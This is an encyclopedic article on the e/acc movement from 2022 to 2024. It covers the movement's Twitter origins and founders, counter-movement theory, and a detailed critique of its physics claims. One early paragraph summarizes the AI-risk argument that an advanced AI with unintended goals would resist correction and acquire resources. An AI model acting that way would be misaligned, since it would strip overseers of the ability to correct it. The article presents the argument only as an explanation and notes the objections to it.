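# Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism as a counter-movement, 2022 to 2024

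## What the argument over AI looked like before May 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose members want companies to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible, with free markets directing the work. Its members are mostly people in and around the American technology industry. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, half as a joke. By the end of 2023, the press treated e/acc as one of two sides in the public argument over AI. People on the other side feared that AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped to prevent one through research, public warnings and regulation.

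Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is one form of techno-optimism, the broader view that technology and economic growth are the main source of human welfare. Many techno-optimists never joined it. Its name combines the names of two older bodies of thought, effective altruism and accelerationism, which previously had little to do with each other.

### Effective altruism and the AI safety field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers and among donors who wanted to compare charities by results, such as the cost of preventing one death by handing out malaria nets. Some members then applied the same accounting to the far future and got very different answers.

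An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, estimated the value of reducing this risk in 2013. He assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for a billion years, with a billion people alive at any one time, each living for a century. That gives about 10^16 future lives, so lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would save a hundred million lives on average, more than any malaria charity could. Critics object that nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of extinction, so the estimate rests on a guess. Others refuse to give people who may never exist the same weight as people who do. Effective altruist donors also continued to fund malaria nets.

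Many effective altruists put AI at or near the top of the list of such risks. Their argument starts with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. Whatever its goals, a capable system will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and acquires resources, which gives it a reason to resist correction. If it is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may not get a second chance to fix its goals. Skeptics could dispute every step, and could also point out that no such system existed in 2022. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not worry about this risk for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

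AI safety, the field that studies the dangers of AI, was tiny for most of its history. Nadia Asparouhova calls it a "cottage research field" in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis. Its early champions were the rationalists, an internet community that sought to think logically and correct cognitive bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. In 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, the forum where people worried about AI gathered. Wealthy technologists supported this work, but Asparouhova compares their support to a financier's patronage of the arts, a sign of goodwill more than of serious engagement.

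By early 2022 the sums had become too large for that comparison. Sam Bankman-Fried had set out at about twenty to "earn to give", making as much money as possible in order to donate it, and had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His foundation launched a grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, on 28 February 2022, according to the launch tweet reproduced by ForkLog (2022). The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022), but these plans depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. The safe development of AI came first in its list of interests, though the staff said the order meant nothing. Four people ran the fund, including William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, and its first open call drew about 1,700 applications. The foundation had existed only since February 2021, according to the EA Forum,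 the movement's main discussion site, and it shut down in November 2022 when FTX collapsed.

In spring 2022, Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new sixth congressional district. It was the first congressional campaign that effective altruists treated as their own. Bankman-Fried also financed Protect Our Future, a political action committee that spent more than $10 million on the race. Flynn lost on 17 May 2022. Effective altruists had gained some political access because they could now outspend almost anyone in a House primary, but they still had no seat in the House.

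### Accelerationism from Warwick to Twitter

Accelerationism had a separate origin, in the philosophy department of the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Nick Land, a lecturer there, and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. From *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, its members took the suggestion that the revolutionary course might be to push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. Land's central claim, based on cybernetics, the study of feedback, is that capitalism behaves like an intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by cutting the heat when it gets warm, and Land thought customs, laws and states stabilize society in a similar way. Markets, in his view, amplify change instead. Profit pays for better machines, which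 yield more profit, and each round comes faster than the last. Prices also pool information that no single person holds, so the whole system searches and improves itself with nobody in charge. Land thought it would end in an artificial intelligence that surpasses humanity and does away with it, and he did not mean this as a warning. The weak step in his argument is from "self-reinforcing" to "intelligent", since an epidemic also reinforces itself without being intelligent.

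The critic Benjamin Noys popularized the word "accelerationism" in 2010 as a label for something he opposed, and the people who then adopted it soon split. Left-accelerationists, chiefly Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, wanted to take over capitalist technology, especially automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism. Land, who had moved to Shanghai, became the main figure of right-accelerationism. He argued that democracy and equality only delay the process, and he preferred states run like companies under a chief executive. Around 2017, a few writers on blogs and Twitter added an "unconditional" variant, which held that nobody can steer the process and that political programs for it, left or right, are therefore irrelevant. People online shortened the three names to l/acc, r/acc and u/acc, and "e/acc" follows the same pattern.

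White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism", but for the hope that racial violence will hasten the collapse of society and make way for a white ethnostate. Every variant that traces back to Warwick is instead about markets and machines. Land's writing about what he calls "hyper-racism" makes the two easier to confuse.

### Techno-optimism before it had an enemy

Most people in Silicon Valley believed technology was good without needing Land to persuade them, and the more thoughtful versions of this optimism began from disappointment. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the American economy had plateaued because the country had used up easy gains such as free land and the schooling of bright people who had previously had none. The investor Peter Thiel made a related complaint in *Zero to One* (2014), contrasting the "definite" optimist, who plans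 a particular future and works to bring it about, with the "indefinite" one, who expects things to improve without knowing how. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, describes much of the startup boom as indefinite optimism, including the 2011 essay in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that software was eating the world.

In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a "new science of progress" that would study how economic, scientific, technological, cultural and organizational advances had raised living standards over the past two centuries, with the aim of producing more of them. A movement called "progress studies" formed around the proposal. A related movement, "abundance", concentrates on removing institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy, public works and scientific research. The tone of these discussions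 was academic. Andreessen's "It's Time to Build", published in April 2020, was angrier. He blamed the shortages of masks, tests and ventilators in the first weeks of the pandemic on a general failure to build, which he also saw in housing, universities, factories and transport. He attributed that failure to inertia, a lack of desire, and incumbents who use regulation to keep out competitors.

Asparouhova describes progress studies as one of several camps that technologists split into after the public turned against their companies in 2016. Another camp read Land, along with the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who wanted to replace liberal democracy with monarchy. Land therefore had readers in the technology industry well before anyone coined "e/acc", though they were a different group from Cowen's readers.

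In March 2022, techno-optimists and effective altruists disagreed about priorities but were not feuding, and a donor could comfortably support both. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, carried the FTX Future Fund's launch notice as *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), which listed economic growth among the causes the fund wanted to support. One reader on the EA Forum found this surprising, noting that effective altruists had generally preferred narrower ways of improving the far future, such as work on a specific existential risk or "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The fund replied that its interest in neglected existential risks such as AI was more robust, but that it also liked the case for growth. The argument over AI was still mainly among specialists. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the argument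 to the general public, in November 2022.

### What makes a counter-movement

Sociologists call organized opposition to an earlier movement a counter-movement. The standard treatment is a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) cites a passage from it that describes counter-movements as networks of people and organizations that "share many of the same objects of concern" as their opponents, make rival claims on the state, and compete with them for press and public attention.

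Scholars disagree about what counts as a counter-movement. Simin Fadaee, writing in Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), notes that some earlier theorists reserved the term for movements that resist social change. Under that definition, people who want faster change could never form a counter-movement. Fadaee prefers to apply the term to any movement that mobilizes against another, whether it favors change or opposes it. Fadaee also insists that a counter-movement must be a movement in its own right, more organized than a crowd and less organized than a bureaucracy, so scattered protests against another cause do not qualify.

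Meyer and Staggenborg gave three conditions for a counter-movement to arise:

1. The original movement shows signs of success.
2. Its goals threaten the interests of some group.
3. Political allies are available to help the opposition organize.

A movement needs only to show signs of success to meet the first condition. One that looks likely to fail threatens nobody, but favorable press coverage or a place on the legislative agenda can alarm opponents. Abortion in the United States is the standard example. After the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the losing side became the more energetic one, and its activists went straight to Congress to seek a constitutional amendment. But Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* dates the start of the opposition earlier. Opponents were already organizing, supported by the Catholic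 Church's infrastructure, when several states loosened their laws and the first freestanding clinic opened in New York in 1970.

The evidence on threatened interests is more mixed. Research on American opposition to climate policy has found that companies and conservative foundations paid for much of it, and Brulle and Aronczyk cite an older view that counter-movements typically represent economic interests under direct challenge. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, tested that view by examining what predicts whether a country has any organization that works against climate action, using data on more than 160 countries between 1990 and 2018. Oil revenue, emissions per person and the size of the industrial sector did not raise the odds. Extensive environmental policy did, as measured by treaties in force, the age of the environment ministry,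 the number of environmental groups and the number of climate laws. They explain that a successful cause gives its opponents a common threat and so a common identity. This supports the first condition well and suggests that the interests in the second need not be financial. It does not show that money is unimportant, because the study records only whether such organizations exist, not how large or influential they become, and most of them are still in the United States.

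Brulle and Aronczyk illustrate the role of allies with the Sagebrush Rebellion, a revolt against federal land law that western ranchers and miners began in 1979. It gained access to power when President Ronald Reagan made one of its leaders, James Watt, Secretary of the Interior. Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is more likely to last if its leaders can present the dispute as a clash over values that run through the whole society, rather than a quarrel about one policy.

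AISLF's *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, a call for papers from the international association of French-speaking sociologists, reports the objection that the scheme is too mechanical because it assumes that a second movement automatically reacts to the first, which leads researchers to expect a backlash wherever a cause succeeds. The objection has force because the three conditions indicate when opposition is likely, but not whether a given group formed as a reaction. One movement can follow another and still have a separate origin. Settling the question requires looking at whom the founders were arguing with at the start, and whether they had a project that they would have pursued without an opponent.

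## How late-night Twitter conversations became a named movement

The founders of e/acc met in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that strangers could join, and none of them used a full real name. The best known, Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whom *Forbes* publicly identified in December 2023. When the conversations began, he worked at X, a research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, on projects he could not discuss even with other Google employees. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a machine transcript of a later Space, Verdon recalls feeling isolated in Mountain View and using the rooms to find like-minded people. He compares the 3 a.m. sessions to campfire talk after a day's hunting.

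Accounts differ on when this started. Verdon said in that session that he thought it was 2021. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, puts it in the pandemic's early days. That is too early, at least for Spaces, because Twitter only began testing the feature in December 2020. The Free Press, in December 2023, dated the start of e/acc to a late-night Space in May 2022 that Jezos hosted with another anonymous account, Bayeslord. But Bayeslord, speaking in March 2023, remembered discussing a Nick Bostrom paper on surveillance and world government with Jezos "last January", apparently January 2022, and said the group took a month or two to lay out its beliefs. The accounts mostly fit together if the group began talking informally in 2021, set out its principles in early 2022 and adopted a name that May.

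Four Twitter users co-founded the movement: @BasedBeff (Verdon's first account), @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. @zestular posted under the display name "swarthy", and the others called him Zesty. @creatine_cycle went by "jayden". Verdon later said all four had been machine learning engineers at big technology companies, but outsiders cannot check this for those who stayed anonymous, such as Bayeslord.

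### The name and the first texts

Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, preserves the first posts in its entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Jayden tagged the other three in a post that read "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Swarthy replied with the name, "e/acc", and its long form. The reply is timestamped 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022 and received 27 likes.

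Jezos gave the same credit nine months later, in a Twitter Space in March 2023. He said effective altruism was popular, so the group "decided to troll them a bit", and he thought Zesty found the name. Zesty had stopped posting by the time Jezos spoke. His account comes from a rough transcript of the Space, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*.

The joke attached the effective altruists' favorite adjective to a program for speeding up the technology that many of them feared most. The "/acc" linked the newcomers to the l/acc, r/acc and u/acc accounts already on Twitter, so only someone who followed both scenes would get the whole joke. More earnest explanations of "effective" came later. In the March 2023 Space, Jezos said it meant that individuals should be effective at contributing to the "techno-capital machine", Land's phrase for markets and technology seen as one self-improving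 system. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming platform Replit, explained the word differently in the same conversation, saying that Marxist accelerationists had expected capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions, while e/acc expected it to keep on giving.

Swarthy published the first newsletter on 31 May, the day the movement was named. It made ten numbered points, interspersed with tweets by Elon Musk, Bayeslord and Jezos. The third point was that nobody can stop the forces of technology and markets. The ninth, in capital letters, was that humans have agency right now and can affect how the process reaches its turning point. The tenth defined e/acc as ideas and practices that seek to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity" and so allow consciousness to flourish. The third and tenth points seem to conflict, since an unstoppable process should not need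 anyone to make it more likely. The eighth point, that whoever first controls AI will have immense influence over the future of consciousness, suggests that people can still shape a process they cannot stop. Swarthy also answered "misconceptions" that e/acc was the same as effective altruism or right-accelerationism.

At 3:20 a.m. on 1 June, Jezos added his own definition, calling e/acc "what you get when ML engineers have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. In another announcement, which The New Atlantis dates to May, he called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited people to join. He later admitted that it was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately crude or unserious provocation. Several users asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

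On 10 July 2022, six weeks after the name appeared, Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on Jezos's Substack newsletter. Later readers treated it as the founding document. In it, they argued from physics that civilization should let markets and technology grow unhindered. They described the notes in the introduction as "quickly put together" after public and private conversations, and ended with a four-point summary and an invitation to follow the founders on Twitter and listen to their Spaces.

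The founders give slightly different accounts of these texts. Bayeslord said in March 2023 that someone had taken notes on a 2 a.m. conversation in front of five people, and that the response shocked the group when it posted them on Substack. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon says he wrote the manifesto with Bayeslord. In February 2024, he described the *Notes* as something he had written for himself, to connect his view of civilization with the thermodynamics he was using at his new company. He also said the very first post had been on an earlier Substack of his that he could no longer access. The *Notes* credit "the original post by Swarthy", and they are better evidence than the later recollections because they were written at the time.

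Accounts of the movement also credited fewer founders as its audience grew. Jayden's post tagged three collaborators. In December 2023, The Free Press named two founders, and Fridman introduced Verdon alone as the movement's creator.

### Short principles and a small target

Most of what is known about the founders' method comes from Bayeslord's description in the March 2023 Space. Five or ten people, perhaps twenty, would improvise in a room at 3 or 4 a.m. The regulars came to think they were describing beliefs that many people in technology already held but had no word for. They gave these beliefs what Bayeslord called a "joke label" and wrote down the principles, mostly without defending them. Bayeslord said they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, and that people on Twitter who already agreed would recognize the principles.

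Bayeslord called this minimizing "legibility" and said the group had done it unintentionally. It turned out to reduce the "attack surface", a computer security term for the places where an intruder can get in. Critics can refute an essay's premises and evidence one by one, and a group of twenty could spend all its time replying. A bare principle gives critics less to refute. It also lets sympathetic readers draw the missing argument from their own experience, such as a project that management cancelled or a friend who has despaired about AI, so people with quite different reasons can adopt the same label. Masad thought their opponents did the opposite. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), the transcript of another Space that month, he says that people worried about AI risk produce enormous amounts of writing, and that anyone who works through it all can no longer think outside its terms.

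This is a plausible account of why the idea survived its first months, but it comes from people explaining their own success. Other joke philosophies were presumably just as vague and still disappeared. The *Notes* were also easier to criticize than Bayeslord's description suggests. They contain more than thirty points and rely on named results in physics and biology. One reader replied with a parody in which a doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to feed the soil. E/acc may have escaped serious criticism in 2022 mainly because few serious critics had heard of it.

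The movement's vagueness also let other people decide what it stood for. In October 2022, the Twitter user @growing_daniel reported that an e/acc supporter at a meetup had told him the point was to let the robots win, murder everyone and explore the galaxy without us. This view had some basis in the *Notes*, which disclaim any special loyalty to biological life. Yet in March 2023 Jezos said he wanted AI that works for humans, and Bayeslord complained of having said "so many times in so many spaces" that there was nothing wrong with alignment work (research on making AI do what people intend).

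### What the pseudonyms, memes and name tags did

Pseudonyms made it safe to join. Verdon said he and his friends used them to state opinions that their employers' public relations departments would have censored. Any engineer who agreed could open an anonymous account and do the same without trouble at work. Anonymous accounts also start with no status. Verdon told Fridman that he wanted people to judge his ideas apart from his career, and compared starting over to restarting a video game he already knew how to beat. Anonymity also let the founders present themselves as underdogs. When the musician Grimes criticized their tone, Jezos told her, "We're just some anons on twitter", and added that they were nobodies. Verdon was by his own account a decently respected scientist, so this was partly a pose.

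Verdon's secrecy led to the loss of his first account, @BasedBeff, which he had registered with a disposable email address. After he tweeted that COVID came from a lab, Twitter locked the account and told him to log in and delete the tweet, but he could not log in. This happened shortly before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Verdon started again as @BasedBeffJezos. He said the new account had just reached 50,000 followers when reporters identified him. Studio Dirt put the figure at 67,100 just after the unmasking, which may have attracted some of the additional followers.

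Memes reached people who would never have opened a philosophical newsletter. Jezos told Grimes that ideas needed "high memetic fitness" (a tendency to get copied) to survive on a platform with algorithmic amplification. He said there was something thoughtful behind the "shitposty memetic package". A user who laughed at a joke could look up the *Notes*, follow the founders and end up in a Space, where there was time for a real argument. Strangers soon made their own jokes. On 19 June 2022, @Andr3jH posted a mock flag for e/acc, with small stars for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting". Grimes worried that this approach favoured whatever was catchiest. Bayeslord answered that the founders chose messages because they believed them and only then worked on the packaging.

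The founders were using the tag "e/acc" in their display names by the time of the first newsletter, which reproduced tweets from "bayeslord (e/acc)" and "Beff Jezos - e/acc". A display name appears beside everything its owner posts, so anyone who copied the tag advertised the movement whatever the subject of the post, and sympathizers could spot one another in the replies. Adding the tag took a few seconds and required no commitment, so it is weak evidence of what its users believed. In September 2023, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) noted the tag in the profiles of Andreessen and of Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and found many different explanations of what it meant.

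### How fast the audience grew

The Free Press gives the most quoted figures for the Spaces. The first conversations drew fewer than ten listeners, later ones drew dozens, and by December 2023 they were attracting up to 10,000, a few times a week. The first figure matches the founders' memories of five to twenty people. The 10,000 is a maximum rather than a typical audience, and The Free Press does not say who counted it or whether all those listeners were present at once. Twitter also displays a running total of everyone who has tuned in, however briefly, which can be much larger than the audience at any one moment.

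In March 2023, Bayeslord claimed that the group had spent "1000s of hours" in Spaces, which is harder to believe if taken literally. Two thousand hours since the start of 2022 would mean more than four and a half hours a day. The claim is more plausible if the talks began in 2021 or if it combines several people's hours.

Bayeslord also said the label went viral very quickly, but the like counts Know Your Meme collected, mostly in spring 2023, show a slower rise.

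| Date | Post | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | Swarthy's reply naming e/acc | 27 |
| 19 June 2022 | The mock flag | 211 |
| 16 October 2022 | A joke that an Adderall shortage was a blow to e/acc | 176 |
| 17 October 2022 | @growing_daniel's complaint | 214 |
| 30 January 2023 | A video mocking calls to use less energy | 1,109 |
| 8 March 2023 | Grimes on "aligned acceleration" | 4,206 |

The encyclopedia's editors picked these posts as examples, so they are not a fair sample, and Grimes already had a large following. Still, the posts show no growth between June and October 2022 and a sharp rise in early 2023. ChatGPT came out in between and gave far more people a reason to care how fast AI was moving. The suppressed demand for optimism that the founders credited for the rise was presumably already there in the summer of 2022.

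### Three conversations in March 2023

The founders reached well beyond their own circle in the first half of March 2023. The first occasion was the Space with Andreessen and Masad on 3 March. That same day, someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA (the numbers that make the model work) on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Masad, who did much of the interviewing, was delighted by the leak.

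The transcript is titled "bayeslord v. pmarca" (pmarca is Andreessen's username), but the conversation was not a contest. Andreessen made a short case for faster growth and asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos replied, "Nailed it." They went on to discuss Land, Lenin's rise to power, the regulation of computer chips and whether the dispute over AI could turn violent. Bayeslord closed by disavowing physical violence in the movement's name. The two pseudonymous accounts benefited mainly from having one of Silicon Valley's most prominent investors talk with them as equals. They also got to tell an origin story to a friendly audience that didn't press them on the details.

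They met more resistance on a technology podcast. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, which the listing site Upcarta dates to 11 March, put Jezos and Bayeslord in conversation with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. People who didn't use Twitter could now hear the founders explain their ideas and face objections. The episode runs for more than two hours. According to its timings, the founders' ideas fill most of the first 56 minutes, the objections start after that, and the case for AI safety has its own segment of about 18 minutes.

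On 12 March the founders held a Space with Grimes, who had never taken part in one before. She called herself "anti-doomer" and agreed with much of what they said, but complained that they still wrote as if only their friends were reading. She said that people had sent her one of their tweets in a panic, and that guests at parties now apologized before suggesting that anyone should try to understand how AI systems work. She warned that frightening people could bring about the regulation that e/acc opposed, and said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to seek it. Jezos replied that their opponents had far more power and that he did not want to "chill". Grimes did not advertise the Space to her followers because she thought this conversation should happen long before an average music fan heard it.

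## The doctrine, from thermodynamics to free markets

Jezos and Bayeslord set out their reasoning in the *Notes* of July 2022. The subtitle promises a "physics-first view" of e/acc, and the argument runs from the behavior of atoms to a case against regulating new technology. The points overlap and come in a loose order, but the main steps are these:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy rearranges itself so as to capture more of it, a process called dissipative adaptation. (Physics, in a stronger form than physicists have shown.)
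2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. (An extrapolation from physics.)
3. Life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same principle. (Partly physics, mostly analogy.)
4. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism find useful patterns within its own lifetime. (Analogy.)
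5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. (Analogy.)
6. A population adapts faster when its members vary more. Central control reduces variety and so slows adaptation. (A theorem from biology, applied to society by analogy.)
7. People should help this process along instead of slowing it down. (A value.)

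Someone can reject the physics and still accept the conclusion. Many economists prefer markets to planning without holding any view about entropy, and Andreessen later argued for acceleration mainly on economic grounds. But the physics made e/acc look like more than a preference for free markets, and it is the part that outsiders can check.

### What England showed about self-replication

For the first step, the founders refer readers to Jeremy England, a physicist who did the relevant work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2013 he published a lower bound on the energy needed for self-replication, and in 2014 he and two colleagues made a broader argument about adaptation. The founders rely on the 2014 argument, which is easier to follow after the 2013 one.

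Both start from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with that of the same process run backward. A critique of e/acc on LessWrong, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, explains it with a billiard table. If someone reversed the balls' velocities on a frictionless table, the balls would retrace their paths exactly. On a real table, the rolling balls warm the cloth slightly, so the cloth's atoms would also have to return that heat as well-timed pushes. This could happen, but nobody will ever see it. Under Crooks's relation, the forward path is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

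England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this from the paths of individual atoms to conditions that a biologist would recognize, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". He then considered a population in which each member copies itself at a rate g, and each new copy falls back at a rate δ into the exact ingredients it came from. In a very short time dt, the chance of a copy forming is g·dt and the chance of that copy reverting is δ·dt. The ratio g/δ therefore measures how irreversible the copying is, and the copying has to produce enough entropy to account for it:

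Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy, in units of k, produced in the replicator and its surroundings each time it makes one copy. If copies form a thousand times as fast as they revert, making each one must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. A population can grow only if g is larger than δ, so growth always produces entropy.

England tested this on an RNA molecule that the biochemists Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce had evolved in the laboratory, which doubles in about an hour. He did not know how fast it reverts to its ingredients, so he used the rate at which water breaks RNA apart, which gives a half-life of about four years, and assumed that true reversal was slower. Four years is about 35,000 times the doubling time, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 10.5, converts to a minimum energy release of 7 kilocalories per mole of new molecules. Measurements suggest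 that the reaction releases about 10, which is quite close to the minimum. DNA lasts for about 30 million years under comparable conditions, which would raise the minimum to 16 kilocalories, more than the reaction releases. DNA therefore could not copy itself this quickly by the same route, and England thought RNA's fragility might have been an advantage early in life's history.

He also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat for a cell of its size and speed. An earlier version, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), put it at less than three times. The figure changed because he revised his model of how a living cell might spontaneously disintegrate into its nutrients. Nobody has observed this happening, so the estimate is rough.

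England comes closest to e/acc when he remarks that, other things being equal, a replicator that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster. But his inequality sets a minimum for dissipation, which does not imply a tendency to dissipate as much as possible. It also limits only the ratio of g to δ, so if both rates double, the population grows twice as fast with the same minimum dissipation. England noted that *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster without releasing any more heat, and that the speed of particular chemical reactions probably limits its growth. He also pointed out that a replicator can compete by being simpler and wearing out sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that physics favors ever more elaborate civilizations.

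Even the link to growth and decay is in dispute. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) considers a molecule X that copies itself from an ingredient A. In the reverse reaction, two X molecules meet and one turns back into A. Because this takes two molecules, its rate rises with the square of their number, so there is no fixed decay rate per molecule to put into the formula. A single X could instead turn back into A unaided, at a fixed rate. But if X disappeared mainly this way, thermodynamics would require A to turn into X unaided faster than X copied itself, and X would then hardly count as a replicator.

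Real replicators avoid the contradiction by decaying into something other than their ingredients. This decay is a separate process, and its speed has no general relation to the entropy that copying produces. Kolchinsky points out that the reversal England assumed to be slow can take as little as a minute per unit of RNA when a by-product of the reaction is plentiful, compared with about four years for breakdown by water. For *E. coli*, the observed death rate is about 5 in 10,000 per generation. At that rate, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimates the actual figure at 330 billion, so the inequality holds but is not useful to biologists.

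Kolchinsky and others accept the general relation between irreversibility and entropy. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived it from different assumptions and, in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some people consider England's version of the second law unnecessary because older ways of accounting for entropy already cover systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. None of them treats it as an error. The founders could not have known of Kolchinsky's objection in 2022, but England's own paper already showed how little the inequality implies about the direction of evolution.

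### Dissipative adaptation

The paper that the founders cite for their first step is Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. It deals with a collection of particles that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while some outside force keeps doing work on it, as sunlight does to a pond. The authors asked which of two possible outcomes, II or III, is more likely after a given time. Their answer, slightly simplified, is:

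ln(probability of II / probability of III) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the difference between the two outcomes. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage. R is the chance of going back to the start in the same time. A high R favors an outcome because low barriers make it easier to move in both directions. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and Φ measures how much that heat varies between routes. If two outcomes match on the first two terms, the system tends toward the one it reaches by releasing more heat, with less variation between routes.

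They illustrate this with a single particle in the middle of three positions, with an equal barrier on each side. Without an outside force, it is equally likely to hop left or right. If an outside force makes the left position and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together, the particle mostly hops left when the barrier is low. The left position is also low at that moment, so the hop releases heat. The particle has the same chance of returning from either side, yet it drifts left. With a barrier ten times the typical thermal energy, the leftward hop is about 150 times as likely as the rightward one when the left barrier is lowest.

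This effect is real, but the founders' version drops most of its conditions. According to the *Notes*, the universe favors whatever captures and uses more free energy. In the equation, heat is one of several factors, and the others can outweigh it. Perunov and colleagues state explicitly that their theory does not predict paths that maximize average dissipation alone. A system can also give off a lot of heat by repeatedly cycling through the same states.

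The heat in the equation is also heat released on the way to an outcome, which may differ greatly from the heat released afterward. A wine glass shattered by a singer's note has absorbed a good deal of energy from the sound, but the broken pieces will absorb very little from the next note. The founders' argument depends on the heat released afterward, since they expect civilizations to keep consuming more. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England warned that the idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true", because reality is more complicated.

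The step to evolution has a similar gap. Perunov and colleagues stress that their argument does not refer to self-replication or natural selection, and they found it mysterious how a physical system could "learn" to absorb energy without either. Natural selection may be a special case of dissipative adaptation, as the founders assert, but the paper does not derive that result.

### Objections to the physics, and what e/acc can answer

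Several of the replies below are ones the founders' texts allow rather than ones they published.

A common objection is that thermodynamics determines which changes can happen, but not how fast. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Chemists study the speed of such changes separately, in the field of kinetics. This is a serious problem for e/acc, whose whole program is to go faster. A defender can reply that the objection applies to the textbook thermodynamics of systems at rest, while the founders invoked newer work on systems far from equilibrium, where time does appear in the equations. The reply is partly right, but England's inequality limits a ratio of two rates, and the 2014 equation gives relative odds that depend on the barriers in each particular system, so predicting how fast a change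 will happen still requires studying its kinetics.

Another complaint concerns a name. The founders write that dissipative adaptation follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which runs three results together:

| Result | What it relates |
|---|---|
| Jarzynski's equality (1997) | The work done on a system in many repeated trials, and the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states |
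| Crooks's relation (1999) | The odds of a process and of its reverse, and the heat released |
| The fluctuation-dissipation theorem (mid-20th century) | A system's response to a small push, and its spontaneous fluctuations near equilibrium |

The mislabeling is forgivable, since the theorems are closely related and the notes were hasty. Jarzynski's equality follows from Crooks's work, and for small disturbances both lead back to the older theorem. The bigger problem is the conclusion drawn from Crooks's relation. Its exponential factor compares a process with its own reverse. A cup that falls and smashes is exponentially more likely than a smashed cup that reassembles itself, but this does not make cups more likely to smash than to stay on the shelf. The claim that "the universe exponentially favors" the future with more entropy compares different futures, which requires the full 2014 equation,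 with all its other terms.

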